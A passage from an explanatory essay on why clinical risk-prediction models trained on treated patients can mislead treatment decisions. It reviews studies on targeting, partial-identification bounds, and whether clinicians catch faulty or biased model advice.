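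This objection is more serious if people in the training data were already receiving the extra treatment. If the treatment is new, it cannot have affected the recorded outcomes, so the risk under current care is the risk the clinician wants to know, that of a patient who gets usual care without the new treatment. A trial comparing the new treatment with usual care would then show how much the treatment changes that risk.

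The extra help in the OxMIV example is probably not new, since some patients in the records must already have had frequent visits, therapy for substance misuse or help with housing. If their clinicians chose them well and the help worked, similar patients will now get scores that understate their risk without it, and the offer of more support may go to someone else. OxMIV could still be useful, since some people offend despite this help and presumably need something. But a clinician can't treat a moderate score as a sign that the patient would be fine without the help.

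A high estimate can be a reason to add to the usual care, but a low estimate is no reason to remove any of it, because that care may be what made the estimate low. In the asthma example, a hospital that used the score only to choose patients for extra monitoring would leave the asthma patients in intensive care, where they are relatively safe. They might miss the extra monitoring, but that would harm them much less than being sent home.

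### Does a high risk show who will benefit?

Even if the extra treatment is new and the estimate is accurate, a clinician with room for only some patients has to decide whether those at highest risk would gain the most from it. They would if the treatment cut everyone's risk by the same proportion. A cut of a quarter, for example, would lower a 40% risk by 10 percentage points but an 8% risk by only 2. But a trial's average result does not establish that the proportional reduction is the same for everyone.

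Researchers can use randomised trials to check whether high risk is a good guide to who will benefit from treatment. A model built on the control group's outcomes estimates risk without the treatment under study, so that treatment cannot have distorted the estimate. If high risk is a poor guide to benefit even under these favourable conditions, it is unlikely to be a good one when past treatment has also distorted the estimate.

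Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, analysed an experiment with more than 53,000 community college students in New York. Some received texts and emails reminding them to renew their financial aid applications. In 2017 the reminders raised the share who applied by the priority deadline from 37% to 43%. The researchers then asked what would have happened if the college could have reminded only half of the students.

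According to Athey and colleagues, starting with students who were moderately likely to apply by themselves would have worked best, with about 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone. Reminding a random half would have achieved about 50%, and a machine-learning model that directly estimated each student's response to the reminders achieved 68%. Choosing the students most likely to apply would have worked reasonably well, but choosing those least likely to apply, the intuitive choice, would have done very poorly.

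Part of the reason may be that a reminder is a weak treatment. It can prompt someone who was already close to applying, but it does little for a student who has dropped out, and the effect was smaller among students no longer enrolled. There is also a mathematical reason. In the researchers' best simple model, the reminder multiplied every student's odds of applying by the same factor. If that factor were 1.3, a student with a 50% chance of applying would gain 6.5 percentage points, but one with a 5% chance would gain only 1.4.

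Job services provide another discouraging example. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes a model that predicted how long people would stay unemployed better than the models other American states had used. But the paper reports that the predicted length of unemployment was generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

Other evidence is more favourable. In *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, Sharma and Wilder (2024) examined five trials of very different treatments: cash grants to poor families in India, job training, small school classes, acupuncture for headaches, and liquorice for sore throats after surgery. In most of them, people at higher risk benefited more on average. But people with the same risk varied widely in how much they gained.

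Sharma and Wilder also found that choosing people by their estimated benefit was substantially better than choosing them by risk, as long as the estimates of benefit were accurate. But to make them that accurate, they had to give their model part of the outcome data in advance, which no real decision-maker could do. With the information actually available in most of the trials, the estimates weren't good enough. Clinicians who need to know how much a treatment would help therefore often have to choose between a very imprecise estimate of that benefit and a fairly precise estimate of risk.

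### When the wrong quantity gives the right decision

Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, explain why a biased estimate can sometimes lead to better decisions than an unbiased one. A treatment decision depends only on whether the benefit reaches some threshold. Suppose a treatment is worth giving if it lowers risk by at least 1 percentage point, and it would lower a particular patient's risk by 5. A biased method whose estimates are always close to 3 will lead to the right decision every time, while an unbiased method whose estimates range from −3 to 13 will sometimes give one below 1 and lead to the wrong decision.

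Estimates of benefit tend to be imprecise because each is the difference between two uncertain quantities, the risk with treatment and the risk without it. An ordinary outcome model estimates only one of these. If people with worse outcomes also tend to benefit more, the extra precision can outweigh the bias.

Fernández-Loría and Provost give an example from advertising. A company had randomly assigned nearly 14 million internet users to see an advertisement or not. One model estimated how much the advertisement would raise each user's chance of buying. The other predicted only who would buy without seeing it, and was trained on just the 15% of users who had not been shown it. However many users were targeted, choosing them with the second model led to at least as many purchases as choosing them with the first.

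This is good evidence that an outcome model can choose well without estimating any effects, but the conditions were favorable. The company had decided at random who saw the advertisement, so the data contained no equivalent of doctors sending their sickest patients to intensive care. Mistakes also did little harm. If bias moves a medical estimate across the threshold, the decision will be wrong, and collecting more of the same data will only make the model repeat the error more consistently.

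A score can rank people correctly by how much they would benefit from treatment even if it doesn't equal that benefit. A higher score only has to always go with a larger benefit, a condition that *Causal Scoring* (Fernández-Loría and Loría, 2022) calls *effect ordering*. A clinic with room for 50 people can then take the 50 with the highest scores. A single decision requires even less of the score, which only has to separate people whose benefit is above a given threshold from those whose benefit is below it.

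The asthma example in the previous section fails both conditions, because the patients with more to gain from intensive care had the lower risk under current care. The order was wrong only because doctors had treated the two groups at such different rates. The complement argument therefore depends less on the size of the bias than on whether it differs between the people the expert is choosing among.

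A service may also have moral reasons to put high-risk people first, even when others would gain more. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* notes that this can fit common views about who deserves help. A service might reasonably decide that the people in the worst position have the strongest claim on it. But this reason assumes that the score identifies those people, and it may miss some whose scores past treatment has lowered.

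### Decisions that leave the outcome alone

Some uses of a prediction avoid most of these difficulties because they don't involve choosing a treatment. Seyedsalehi and colleagues mention informing patients and clinicians about prognosis, and selecting patients for trials. Care planning is often similar. A hospital may want to know how many beds it will need next month, or a family whether to arrange help at home. If the patients will receive the usual care whatever the prediction is, their risk under current care is the right number to use.

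For instance, a hospital that expects 200 pneumonia patients with asthma, and treats them as hospitals did in the invented example, should plan for about 15 deaths, or 7.5% of 200. The untreated risk of 30% would be useless for this planning. The 7.5% figure is less suitable for an individual once the treatment decision has been made. For a patient already in intensive care, the right figure is the treated risk of 5%.

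Diagnosis is safer still. Alur and colleagues chose X-rays partly because a radiologist's opinion can't affect whether a lung has already collapsed, though it may affect later treatment. If an expert disagrees with the algorithm about a collapsed lung, a further examination can often settle the question.

However, information about prognosis usually ends up influencing treatment. Seyedsalehi and colleagues also suggest using risk models to support safety planning after self-harm, but a safety plan is meant to prevent the outcome that the model predicts. In the lung cancer example from the first section, an accurate forecast led the clinician to withhold useful radiotherapy. The same forecast would have been suitable for discussing how the patient wanted to spend the coming months.

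## What would an expert have to know to correct the estimate?

A clinician who uses an estimate to choose a treatment has to convert the risk under current care into the risk without treatment. These differ by the share of similar past patients who had the treatment, multiplied by its average effect on those patients. The unseen-error argument is based on the fact that nobody can work out either number from the estimate itself.

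In a hypothetical example, two groups of patients have pneumonia, and the treatment is admission to hospital. Within each group, the patients doctors admitted were otherwise like those they sent home. The hospital wants to admit anyone whose risk of death without admission is above 15%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated risk | 8% | 30% |
| Treated risk | 3% | 5% |
| Share admitted in the past | 10% | 90% |
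| Risk under current care (the displayed estimate) | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Right decision | Send home | Admit |

The doctor sees 7.5% for a patient from either group. If the doctor sends both groups home, 30 of every 100 patients in group B will die, compared with 5 if they are admitted. If the doctor has learned to distrust low estimates and admits both groups, the hospital will fill its beds with group A patients it meant to send home. Doubling the estimate or adding ten points won't help, because any correction that depends only on the displayed number gives the same result for both groups.

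Knowing one of the two missing numbers may not be enough. Suppose the doctor knows that colleagues admitted 90% of similar patients, but not how much admission helped. The untreated risk could be anything from 7.5%, if admission made no difference, to 75%, if it prevented every death.

Experts can learn some of this from experience. The Pittsburgh doctors could explain the asthma pattern because they knew how hospitals treat asthma. But a model combines many characteristics, and the doctor needs to know what share of people with the same combination were treated. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics make more than a million combinations, and some of the Pittsburgh models used more than 40 characteristics. The effect of treatment is even harder to learn from experience, because a doctor never sees how an admitted patient would have fared at home.

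A larger dataset would not show how admitted patients would have fared at home, because that outcome would be missing for every admitted patient it added. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) distinguishes statistical imprecision, which shrinks as a sample grows, from identification problems, which remain at any sample size, and gives missing outcomes as one example of the latter.

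Recent treatments are sometimes an exception, because records from before the treatment existed show the untreated risk directly. *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2024) uses such records for the Covid-19 drug Paxlovid. It assumes that the risk without the drug has stayed the same for people with the same recorded characteristics. The untreated risk also gives a minimum for how many of the patients doctors chose to treat would otherwise have died. If 90 of 100 patients would die untreated and doctors treated 50, that minimum is 40, however the doctors chose the 50.

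### Why extra information should help

The best reply to the unseen-error argument comes from decision theory. Extra information cannot worsen the expected result for decision-makers who know how it was produced and use it correctly, because they can always ignore it. *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) applies this to medicine: the best achievable result for patients improves as clinicians observe more about them, provided the new information changes the best care for someone.

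An inaccurate estimate can still be useful to an expert who knows how it is wrong. A thermometer that always reads two degrees low is as useful as a correct one to somebody who knows about the error. Similarly, a doctor who can tell the two groups apart and knows the figures in the table can read 7.5% as an untreated risk of 8% in group A and 30% in group B. A doctor who can't tell them apart, but knows that they are equally common, can work out that the average untreated risk is 19% and admit everyone. That policy wastes beds, but it's the best one available with so little information, and the estimate hasn't made it any worse.

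Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, turn this reply into an equation. Let *H* be what the expert already knows and *A* the model's advice. For common measures of error,

*improvement from the advice = v(A | H) − misuse penalty*

Here *v*(*A* | *H*) is the improvement that an ideal user would get from adding the advice to what the expert knows, and it is never negative. The misuse penalty measures how much worse the expert's decisions are than the ideal user's. Advice therefore does harm exactly when the penalty exceeds this improvement. To avoid the penalty altogether, the expert would need to know how reliable both sources are and when they tend to agree, and Amin and colleagues think few people come close to knowing this.

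The ideal improvement can be substantial. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) compared human decisions with the predictions of several AI models. Every model captured at least 20% of the total available information value that the human decisions left unused, and the human decisions also contained information that the models lacked. But the 20% figure measures what an ideal user could gain, so it excludes the misuse penalty.

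*AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how large the penalty can be. A doctor predicts an outcome from up to three test results. The correct weights for the tests are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but the doctor believes they are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. With no results, the doctor's average squared error is 0.14. Although the first test is the most informative, the doctor overreacts to it, so seeing all three results raises the error to 0.2525. The error is lowest, at 0.0925, when the doctor sees only the second and third results.

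In this example the test results are correct, but the doctor misjudges what they imply. A doctor who reads a patient's risk under current care as the risk without treatment makes the same kind of mistake. The theorem is sound, but it assumes that the decision-maker knows how the information was produced. For a model trained on treated patients, the doctor would have to know the historical treatment policy and how well the treatment worked, the two things the doctor was missing.

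### Counting the same evidence twice

An expert can also go wrong by misjudging how much of their own knowledge is already in the estimate. Amin and colleagues describe a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. Considered alone, a flag from either one means a 6.5% chance of disease. If both flag the patient and they relied on separate evidence, the chance is 83.1%. But if the system used the same evidence as the doctor and always reached the same conclusion, its agreement would add no information and the chance would still be 6.5%. A doctor who took that agreement for independent confirmation would greatly overestimate the chance of disease.

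Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect, and they measure the overlap by λ, the share of the system's evidence that the expert already has. In their model, precision is one divided by the variance of a source's errors. Let τ<sub>A</sub> be the precision of the advice, τ<sub>H</sub> that of the expert's own information and τ<sub>0</sub> that of what anyone would believe beforehand. Advice makes an expert with this bias less accurate when

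τ<sub>A</sub> < (2λ − 1)(τ<sub>0</sub> + τ<sub>H</sub>)

If the expert already has less than half of the system's evidence, the right-hand side is negative and the advice always helps. If the overlap is 80% and τ<sub>0</sub> + τ<sub>H</sub> is 10, advice with a precision below 6 does harm. So the most dangerous model for such a doctor is a weak one based mostly on evidence the doctor already has.

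In prognosis, experts and models often both take into account how ill the patient looks. Suppose a model gives a 5% risk for most patients of a certain type and 10% for those who are breathing fast. A doctor sees a patient struggling for breath and doubles the estimate from 10% to 20%. If the model has already fully accounted for the fast breathing, the doctor has counted it twice, and the patient crosses the 15% threshold only because of that mistake.

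Past treatment makes this harder to judge. Fast breathing might raise the untreated risk from 5% to 20%, while the model predicts only 10% because doctors treated most of these patients intensively. Doubling the estimate would then be right. The doctor sees the same patient and the same 10% in both situations, so they cannot tell whether the adjustment counts the same evidence twice or corrects for risk that past treatment hid.

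Sometimes the doctor's own opinion is the evidence that gets counted twice. In *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) point out that hospital records contain traces of what clinicians already suspect, such as an unplanned blood test or a call to a specialist. Models can make good use of these traces. In one study they cite, of about 42.9 million hospital stays, models given only administrative data and records of staff activity came close to the published accuracy of models that used full records.

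A worried doctor might order a test, see the patient's score rise because of the order, and take the higher score as confirmation. Yang and colleagues prove that this confirmation can be illusory. If the order adds no information about the outcome beyond the doctor's existing judgement and the model's other inputs, neither does the score, even though it can still predict the outcome very well.

The evidence from sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is mixed. According to Yang and colleagues, an early version of a widely used American sepsis model had an AUC of 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for the condition. The AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when researchers excluded predictions made after signs that staff were planning treatment. Yang and colleagues warn that this exclusion also changes which patients are compared, so the drop doesn't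 measure how much of the model's performance came from clinicians' judgement. In a similar test of an updated version, the AUC fell only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90, so the problem may be slight there even if it was serious in the early version.

The same score can also mean different risks, depending on which staff's judgement went into it. In a constructed example by Yang and colleagues, a model gives a 75% risk whenever clinicians have acted on a concern. It learned this from two equally large groups of clinicians, whose concerns are right 90% and 60% of the time, so the 75% is too low for the first group's patients and too high for the second's. To correct it, a doctor would have to know how reliable the colleagues who acted on the concern are.

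### Advice that stops the search

Advice can also lead to worse decisions even when the expert interprets it perfectly. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, study decision-makers who receive advice and then choose how much more information to gather, which takes time or effort. In one example, a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient who belongs to one of three types.

| Type of patient | Share of patients | Value of treatment |
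|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 10% | +3 |
| Mildly ill | 30% | +1 |
| Treatment is harmful | 60% | −3 |

Without advice, the doctor benefits from running tests before deciding. The resulting decisions are worth 0.364 per patient on average, and subtracting 0.244 for the effort of testing leaves 0.120.

Now the doctor gets an AI system that identifies every severely ill patient without error. The doctor treats those patients straight away, which is worth an average of 0.1 × 3 = 0.300 per patient across all patients. Treatment would harm two-thirds of the rest and help one-third a little. Further testing is no longer worth the effort, so the doctor stops testing and treats none of them. The mildly ill patients whom testing would have identified now miss a treatment that would have helped them. The decisions are worth 17.6% less than before, although the doctor is better off after counting the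 effort saved.

This is consistent with the theorem about extra information, which applies to the decision-maker's whole objective, including the cost of testing, but patients mostly care about the decision. Chen and colleagues prove that, in their model, advice can't worsen decisions when only two states matter, such as having a disease or not. Choosing a treatment often involves more than two, because patients may gain a lot, gain a little or be harmed.

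The example is a mathematical possibility with invented values, so it gives no indication of how often doctors stop too early. But follow-up questions are one of the few ways an expert could discover a distorted estimate. A doctor reassured by 7.5% may not ask why a patient with chest pain scores so low, or how colleagues usually treat such patients. (How experts behave in experiments is the subject of the next section.)

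### What follows without an exact correction

Sometimes an expert needs to know only whether the untreated risk is above or below the threshold for treatment. For a treatment that always prevents the illness, this threshold is the burden of treatment divided by the harm of the illness (Manski, 2026, *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*). If the burden is 3 and the harm is 20, the threshold is 15%.

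For a patient with a displayed risk of 7.5%, the doctor therefore needs to know only whether past treatment lowered the estimate by more than 7.5 points. That depends on the share treated and the effect together:

| Share of similar past patients treated | Average effect that would put the untreated risk at 15% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 75 points |
| 25% | 30 points |
| 50% | 15 points |
| 90% | 8.3 points |

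Hardly any treatment lowers the risk of death by 75 points. A doctor who is confident that few similar patients had the treatment, as in group A, can therefore rely on the low estimate without knowing the treatment's effect. If nearly all of them had it, as in group B, even a modest effect would make the low estimate misleading.

A doctor who knows neither number can still draw a conclusion if the treatment works. If it helped the people who got it, on average, the untreated risk is at least as high as the risk under current care. The other limit comes from the people who went without. As before, *p* is the share treated, *b* is the risk of the treated people and *c* is the risk of the rest. Let *d* be the risk the rest would have had with the treatment. Then:

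- risk under current care = *pb* + (1 − *p*)*c*
- treated risk = *pb* + (1 − *p*)*d*

If the treatment would also have helped the people who went without, then *d* is no higher than *c*, and the treated risk is no higher than the risk under current care. Together:

*treated risk ≤ risk under current care ≤ untreated risk*

Economists often make the stronger assumption that treatment harms nobody. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains that researchers can then set limits on the result of one treatment using the outcomes of people who had a different one, as well as those who had it. In group B, 3 of every 100 patients went home and died, and 90 were admitted. With no assumptions about the treatment or about whom doctors chose to admit, the untreated risk could be anything from 3%, if all 90 would have survived at home, to 93%, if none would. If admission harms nobody,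 the 4.5 per 100 who died after being admitted would also have died at home, so the lower limit rises to 7.5% while the upper limit stays at 93%.

Past treatment can only have made the estimate too low, so a high estimate can support adding treatment, but a low one can't by itself justify withholding it. Suppose the threshold for treatment is an untreated risk of 15%. If the displayed risk is 20%, the patient's group is above the threshold whatever the old policy was, and correcting the estimate would strengthen the case for treatment. If the displayed risk is 7.5%, the group could still be above the threshold, because the untreated risk has no useful upper limit.

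A high predicted risk of death doesn't show that treatment is futile either. Suppose the displayed risk is 85% and half of similar patients had the treatment. The untreated risk could be 95% and the treated risk 75%, in which case treatment would save one patient in five.

Suppose the estimated risk of death is 85%, and 90% of the past patients behind that estimate were treated. Of every 100 patients, 85 died, and at most 10 of those were untreated, so at least 75 of the 90 treated patients died, or about 83%. The doctor then knows that most patients will die even with treatment. But if all of them would have died without it, treatment still saves one in six. The patient and doctor must decide whether that is worth the burden of treatment, and they can't do so from the 85% alone.

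The same problem arises when everyone in the data had the treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues give the example of EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery. Some have suggested using it to decide whether to operate. Its data came only from people who had surgery, so a high score means the operation is risky, but a doctor can't tell from it whether the patient would do better or worse without surgery.

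### High risk and small benefit

The bounds limit the treated and untreated risks separately but allow almost any difference between them. Suppose the displayed risk is 40% and half of similar patients had the treatment. The untreated and treated risks could be 41% and 39%, a treatment effect of 2 percentage points, or 70% and 10%, an effect of 60 points.

This limits what a doctor can conclude from a high estimate. A doctor can decide whether to treat from a threshold for untreated risk alone only if treatment prevents every case or the doctor already knows how well it works. With a burden of 3 and a harm of 20, treatment is worth giving only if it lowers the risk by at least 15 percentage points. The patients in group B should therefore be treated, because treatment lowers their risk by 25 points, but a patient with a 41% risk that treatment would lower by only 2 points should not.

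Krishnadas, Leighton and Jones, the psychiatrists who replied to Seyedsalehi and colleagues, make a similar point about individuals. They imagine two patients with similar test results, each with an 80% risk that antipsychotic drugs will cause metabolic syndrome, a cluster of problems such as raised blood sugar and blood fats. One would improve if doctors concentrated on blood fats, while the other would hardly change without aggressive treatment of blood sugar. A clinician who sees 80% for both can't tell which patient needs which treatment.

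### When the bounds fail

The bounds hold only if treatment helped, and a harmful treatment can reverse them. Suppose everyone in a group had a 10% risk without treatment, and half took a drug that raised their risk to 30%. The displayed risk would be 20%, twice the untreated risk. A doctor applying the 15% threshold would then prescribe the drug, even though the displayed risk exceeds the threshold only because the drug raised it.

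The bounds can also fail because doctors chose the right patients to treat. Suppose an operation lowers the risk for half the patients from 30% to 10% but would raise it for the other, frailer half from 10% to 40%. Surgeons operate only on the first half, so the risk under current care, which is the displayed estimate, is 10%. The risk would be 20% if nobody had the operation and 25% if everybody did. The estimate is lower than both because surgeons operate only on the patients who benefit. The untreated risk is still at least as high as the estimate, but a doctor can no longer assume that operating on everyone would bring the risk below the estimate.

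The displayed number also has to be a risk under current care. If the developer used only untreated patients, or entered treatment as a predictor, the estimate may fall outside the bounds. The estimate also has to be accurate for the clinic that uses it. A model from a hospital with different patients or different home care may give estimates that are too high or too low, apart from any effect of past treatment.

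Finally, the bounds apply to the average across all patients with the same model inputs. If the displayed risk is 20%, these patients' average untreated risk is at least 20%, but a doctor may see that one of them is much less ill than the others. That patient's untreated risk could be 5%, and the doctor would be right to set the estimate aside. However, the doctor has to be sure that the inputs don't already account for whatever makes the patient look well.

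## Do experts notice wrong estimates, and does showing the model's workings help?

The best field evidence that experts override wrong estimates comes from the child abuse hotline in Allegheny County. In August 2016 the county began showing call workers a risk score to help them decide which calls to investigate. It later discovered that a technical fault had produced some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault to study how the workers had responded to the wrong scores.

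The score ran from 1 to 20. Two models estimated each child's chance of removal from home and of another referral to the hotline, and the worker saw the highest score for any child on the call. If a child's removal score reached 18, the system labelled the call a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker who wanted to close it needed a supervisor's approval. The models received some wrong inputs because database queries sometimes returned a zero when the records held a different value, for instance about a family's history with the agency. Most displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off.

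The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions in 11,802 cases. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, but about 30% of the rest. Among calls that should have had the mandatory label, they investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. When the label appeared by mistake, they investigated 57% of the calls, compared with 66% of all calls that had the label.

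The workers did take the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after it was introduced, but the share rose from 58% to 71% for calls that should have been labelled mandatory. Their overrides also seem to have been sensible. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

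The workers had information that the faulty score lacked. They heard the call, could look up the family's correct history in the county's data system, and had experience making these decisions without a score. A worker who saw a long history of referrals next to a low score had an obvious reason to doubt the score.

However, the workers may not have noticed any errors. A worker who considers the call and the records as well as the score will often make the decision that the correct score would have suggested, without suspecting that the score is wrong. The family gets the same decision either way, but we can't conclude that the workers would have caught an error if the call and the records hadn't contradicted it.

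The workers were less successful with scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they investigated these calls about as often as calls that correctly received the same score. A study cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues found a different pattern among judges in Maryland who received wrong sentencing recommendations because of human errors. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh, but were more likely to go along with mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. Experts may therefore correct errors in one direction and miss them in the other.

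The study also measured the workers against the correctly calculated score, not the child's true risk. That score came from records of families the county had already dealt with. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) point out in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* that a social worker's visit may itself reduce the danger to a child. If past visits had made a certain kind of family look safe, a worker who rightly distrusted a low score for such a family would have counted as mistaken.

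Faulty inputs can also go uncorrected for years. Many British general practices used QRISK2, the predecessor of QRISK3, through the SystmOne record system. In April 2016 SystmOne's supplier found errors in how the system converted patients' records into QRISK2 inputs. Scores since 2009 may have been inaccurate, according to a letter to GPs that Pulse published, although GPs who typed in the details themselves got correct scores.

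Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA (2016), reported that the errors included both overestimates and underestimates and that the overall risk to patients was low. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* reported that only a "handful" of people, whose scores had crossed a treatment threshold, would need to see their GP again. It is unclear how many GPs had doubted a score before 2016. Most of the errors were apparently too small to change a decision, and a GP who sees 8% instead of 9% has little reason to check.

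### Clinicians who followed bad advice

Clinicians have done much worse in experiments. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They diagnosed two patients without help and six with predictions from an AI model. For three of the six, the researchers had deliberately biased the model.

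The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without help. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased model lowered it by 11.3. On these averages, the advice would lower overall accuracy if bias affected more than about one case in five.

The biases were crude, with one model giving a high chance of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Half the participants also saw a heatmap highlighting the parts of the X-ray that the model had relied on. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps drew attention to plainly irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points with the heatmaps. This was 2.3 points less than the fall without them, a difference small enough to be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2).

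This is evidence of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a computer's output instead of checking for oneself. It can lead people to miss a problem the computer did not flag, or to follow a recommendation despite evidence against it.

In their experiment, Jabbour and colleagues assigned the advice at random, so they could measure how much harm it did, but no real patient depended on the answers. The Allegheny County call workers were making real decisions about children and could look up the original records. The tasks also differed. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova note that research on automation bias has mostly used diagnosis and similar tasks, where a right answer already exists. Research on forecasts has more often found that people reject good advice after seeing the computer make mistakes.

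Experience seems to protect experts only partly from wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

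*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a recent simulation with radiology residents, is closer to prognosis because it used risk estimates. It also found that training was strongly protective (odds ratio 0.09), but this figure is very uncertain because the study had only 20 residents.

Teaching doctors about AI does not stop its errors from misleading them either. In a trial described in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases. They could consult ChatGPT if they wished, and about 70% did. The researchers had inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions for one group, and this group's diagnostic reasoning scores were significantly lower.

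Warnings may help somewhat. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports experiments in which warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI system's bias, although the task was to classify invented tissue samples for invented diseases. A general warning also does not identify which patients' estimates are wrong.

### Wrong answers with good support

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) examines in more detail when doctors resist bad advice. In the study, 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions, first on their own. They then saw the answer from an AI system called CORA and the sources it cited, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answer.

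CORA raised the physicians' overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When CORA gave a wrong answer to a physician who had started with the right one, the physician kept the right answer in 31 of 48 cases.

But their resistance depended heavily on the citations. Physicians kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases when no source seemed to support CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. These numbers are small, and because the researchers did not assign the citations at random, the wrong answers with convincing citations may also have been on harder questions. Trusting a supported answer was usually reasonable, since CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found support, compared with 65.8% of the others.

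An estimate distorted by past treatment can look well supported even though it is wrong. If a doctor asks why a patient with a history of chest pain has a low predicted risk, the correct explanation is that many similar patients survived. Those outcomes are real, and further checks against the same records would confirm them.

This makes errors caused by past treatment harder to detect than errors from the other sources. Someone can find a faulty input by looking up the facts, such as a family's earlier referrals. A careful clinician might notice a crude bias like "over 80 means pneumonia" because it conflicts with medical knowledge. But when past treatment causes the error, every input can be correct and the estimate can match the recorded outcomes, so neither check would expose it.

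None of these studies directly tested whether experts notice estimates distorted by past treatment. Such a test would need patients whose untreated risk is known, perhaps from the control group of a trial. Researchers could show doctors estimates from models trained under different historical treatment policies, and see whether the doctors withheld treatment from patients whose estimates were too low. Until someone does this, the call workers' success with faulty inputs is only weak evidence that experts can correct for past treatment. The experiments on diagnosis are also indirect evidence, but they are more worrying because clinicians followed advice that should have been easier to recognise as wrong.

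### What clinicians expect to do with a prediction

Interviews give some idea of whether clinicians would think to look for this problem. ALERT is a machine-learning model that predicts whether a patient with advanced cancer will die within six months, in order to prompt earlier conversations about what the patient wants. Before it was introduced, Krishnamurthy, Besculides and colleagues interviewed 19 oncologists, nurses, social workers and other clinicians about how they would use it (*Multidisciplinary clinician perceptions on utility of a machine learning tool (ALERT)*, 2025).

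A biased estimate would pose little risk in most of the uses they described. They expected to start conversations sooner, refer patients to palliative care earlier and give families time to prepare. One nurse practitioner recalled a vascular surgeon who had wanted to amputate a limb of a patient with very little time left. The nurse practitioner hoped that seeing a prediction would lead such a surgeon to call the oncologist first.

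One gastrointestinal oncologist wanted patient-specific figures "to talk about why not offering chemotherapy is reasonable". But a high predicted risk of death under current care doesn't show whether chemotherapy would help.

The clinicians did not intend to defer to the model. One nurse practitioner expected only a number from it and thought clinicians should supply the judgement. An oncologist wanted to see data on its accuracy before changing any decision. This is sensible, but such data would not reveal whether past treatment had distorted the predictions.

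Another oncologist came closest to raising the treatment problem, remarking that "therapies change, trials become available", which could make a prediction out of date, but this concerns future treatments. None of the seven themes that Krishnamurthy and colleagues drew from the interviews was about how past treatment had shaped the records. This is only a hint that the issue does not readily come to mind, because the interviewers didn't ask about it specifically and people may behave differently once they have the tool.

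Clinicians may also value predictions for the reassurance they give, which makes errors harder to find. *Facilitators and Barriers of the Use of Prognostic Models* (Hu, van Hoorn and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies of clinicians' views in emergency neurology, such as the care of strokes and head injuries. In six, clinicians liked that a model could reassure them about their own judgement, while mistrust of the data came up in three. But a model's agreement does little to confirm a doctor's judgement if both relied on the same evidence.

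### Models that a person can read

The readable model that Caruana and colleagues ran on the Pittsburgh records was an *additive model*, which learns a separate curve for each characteristic and adds the results together:

*log odds of death = baseline + f<sub>1</sub>(age) + f<sub>2</sub>(asthma) + f<sub>3</sub>(blood urea) + …*

The odds are the probability of death divided by the probability of survival, so a risk of 20% means odds of 0.25. Each *f* is a curve that a person can look at, and it can take any shape. Logistic regression has the same structure but allows only straight lines. In the pneumonia model, the age curve was about −0.25 for patients under 50 and rose to about 0.35 for those over 85. This difference of 0.6 multiplies the odds of death by about 1.8 if the patients are otherwise the same.

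The full model had 46 such curves, one per characteristic, and ten terms for pairs of characteristics, such as age and cancer. Being readable did not make its predictions worse on these records. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which combine many decision trees and are hard to inspect.

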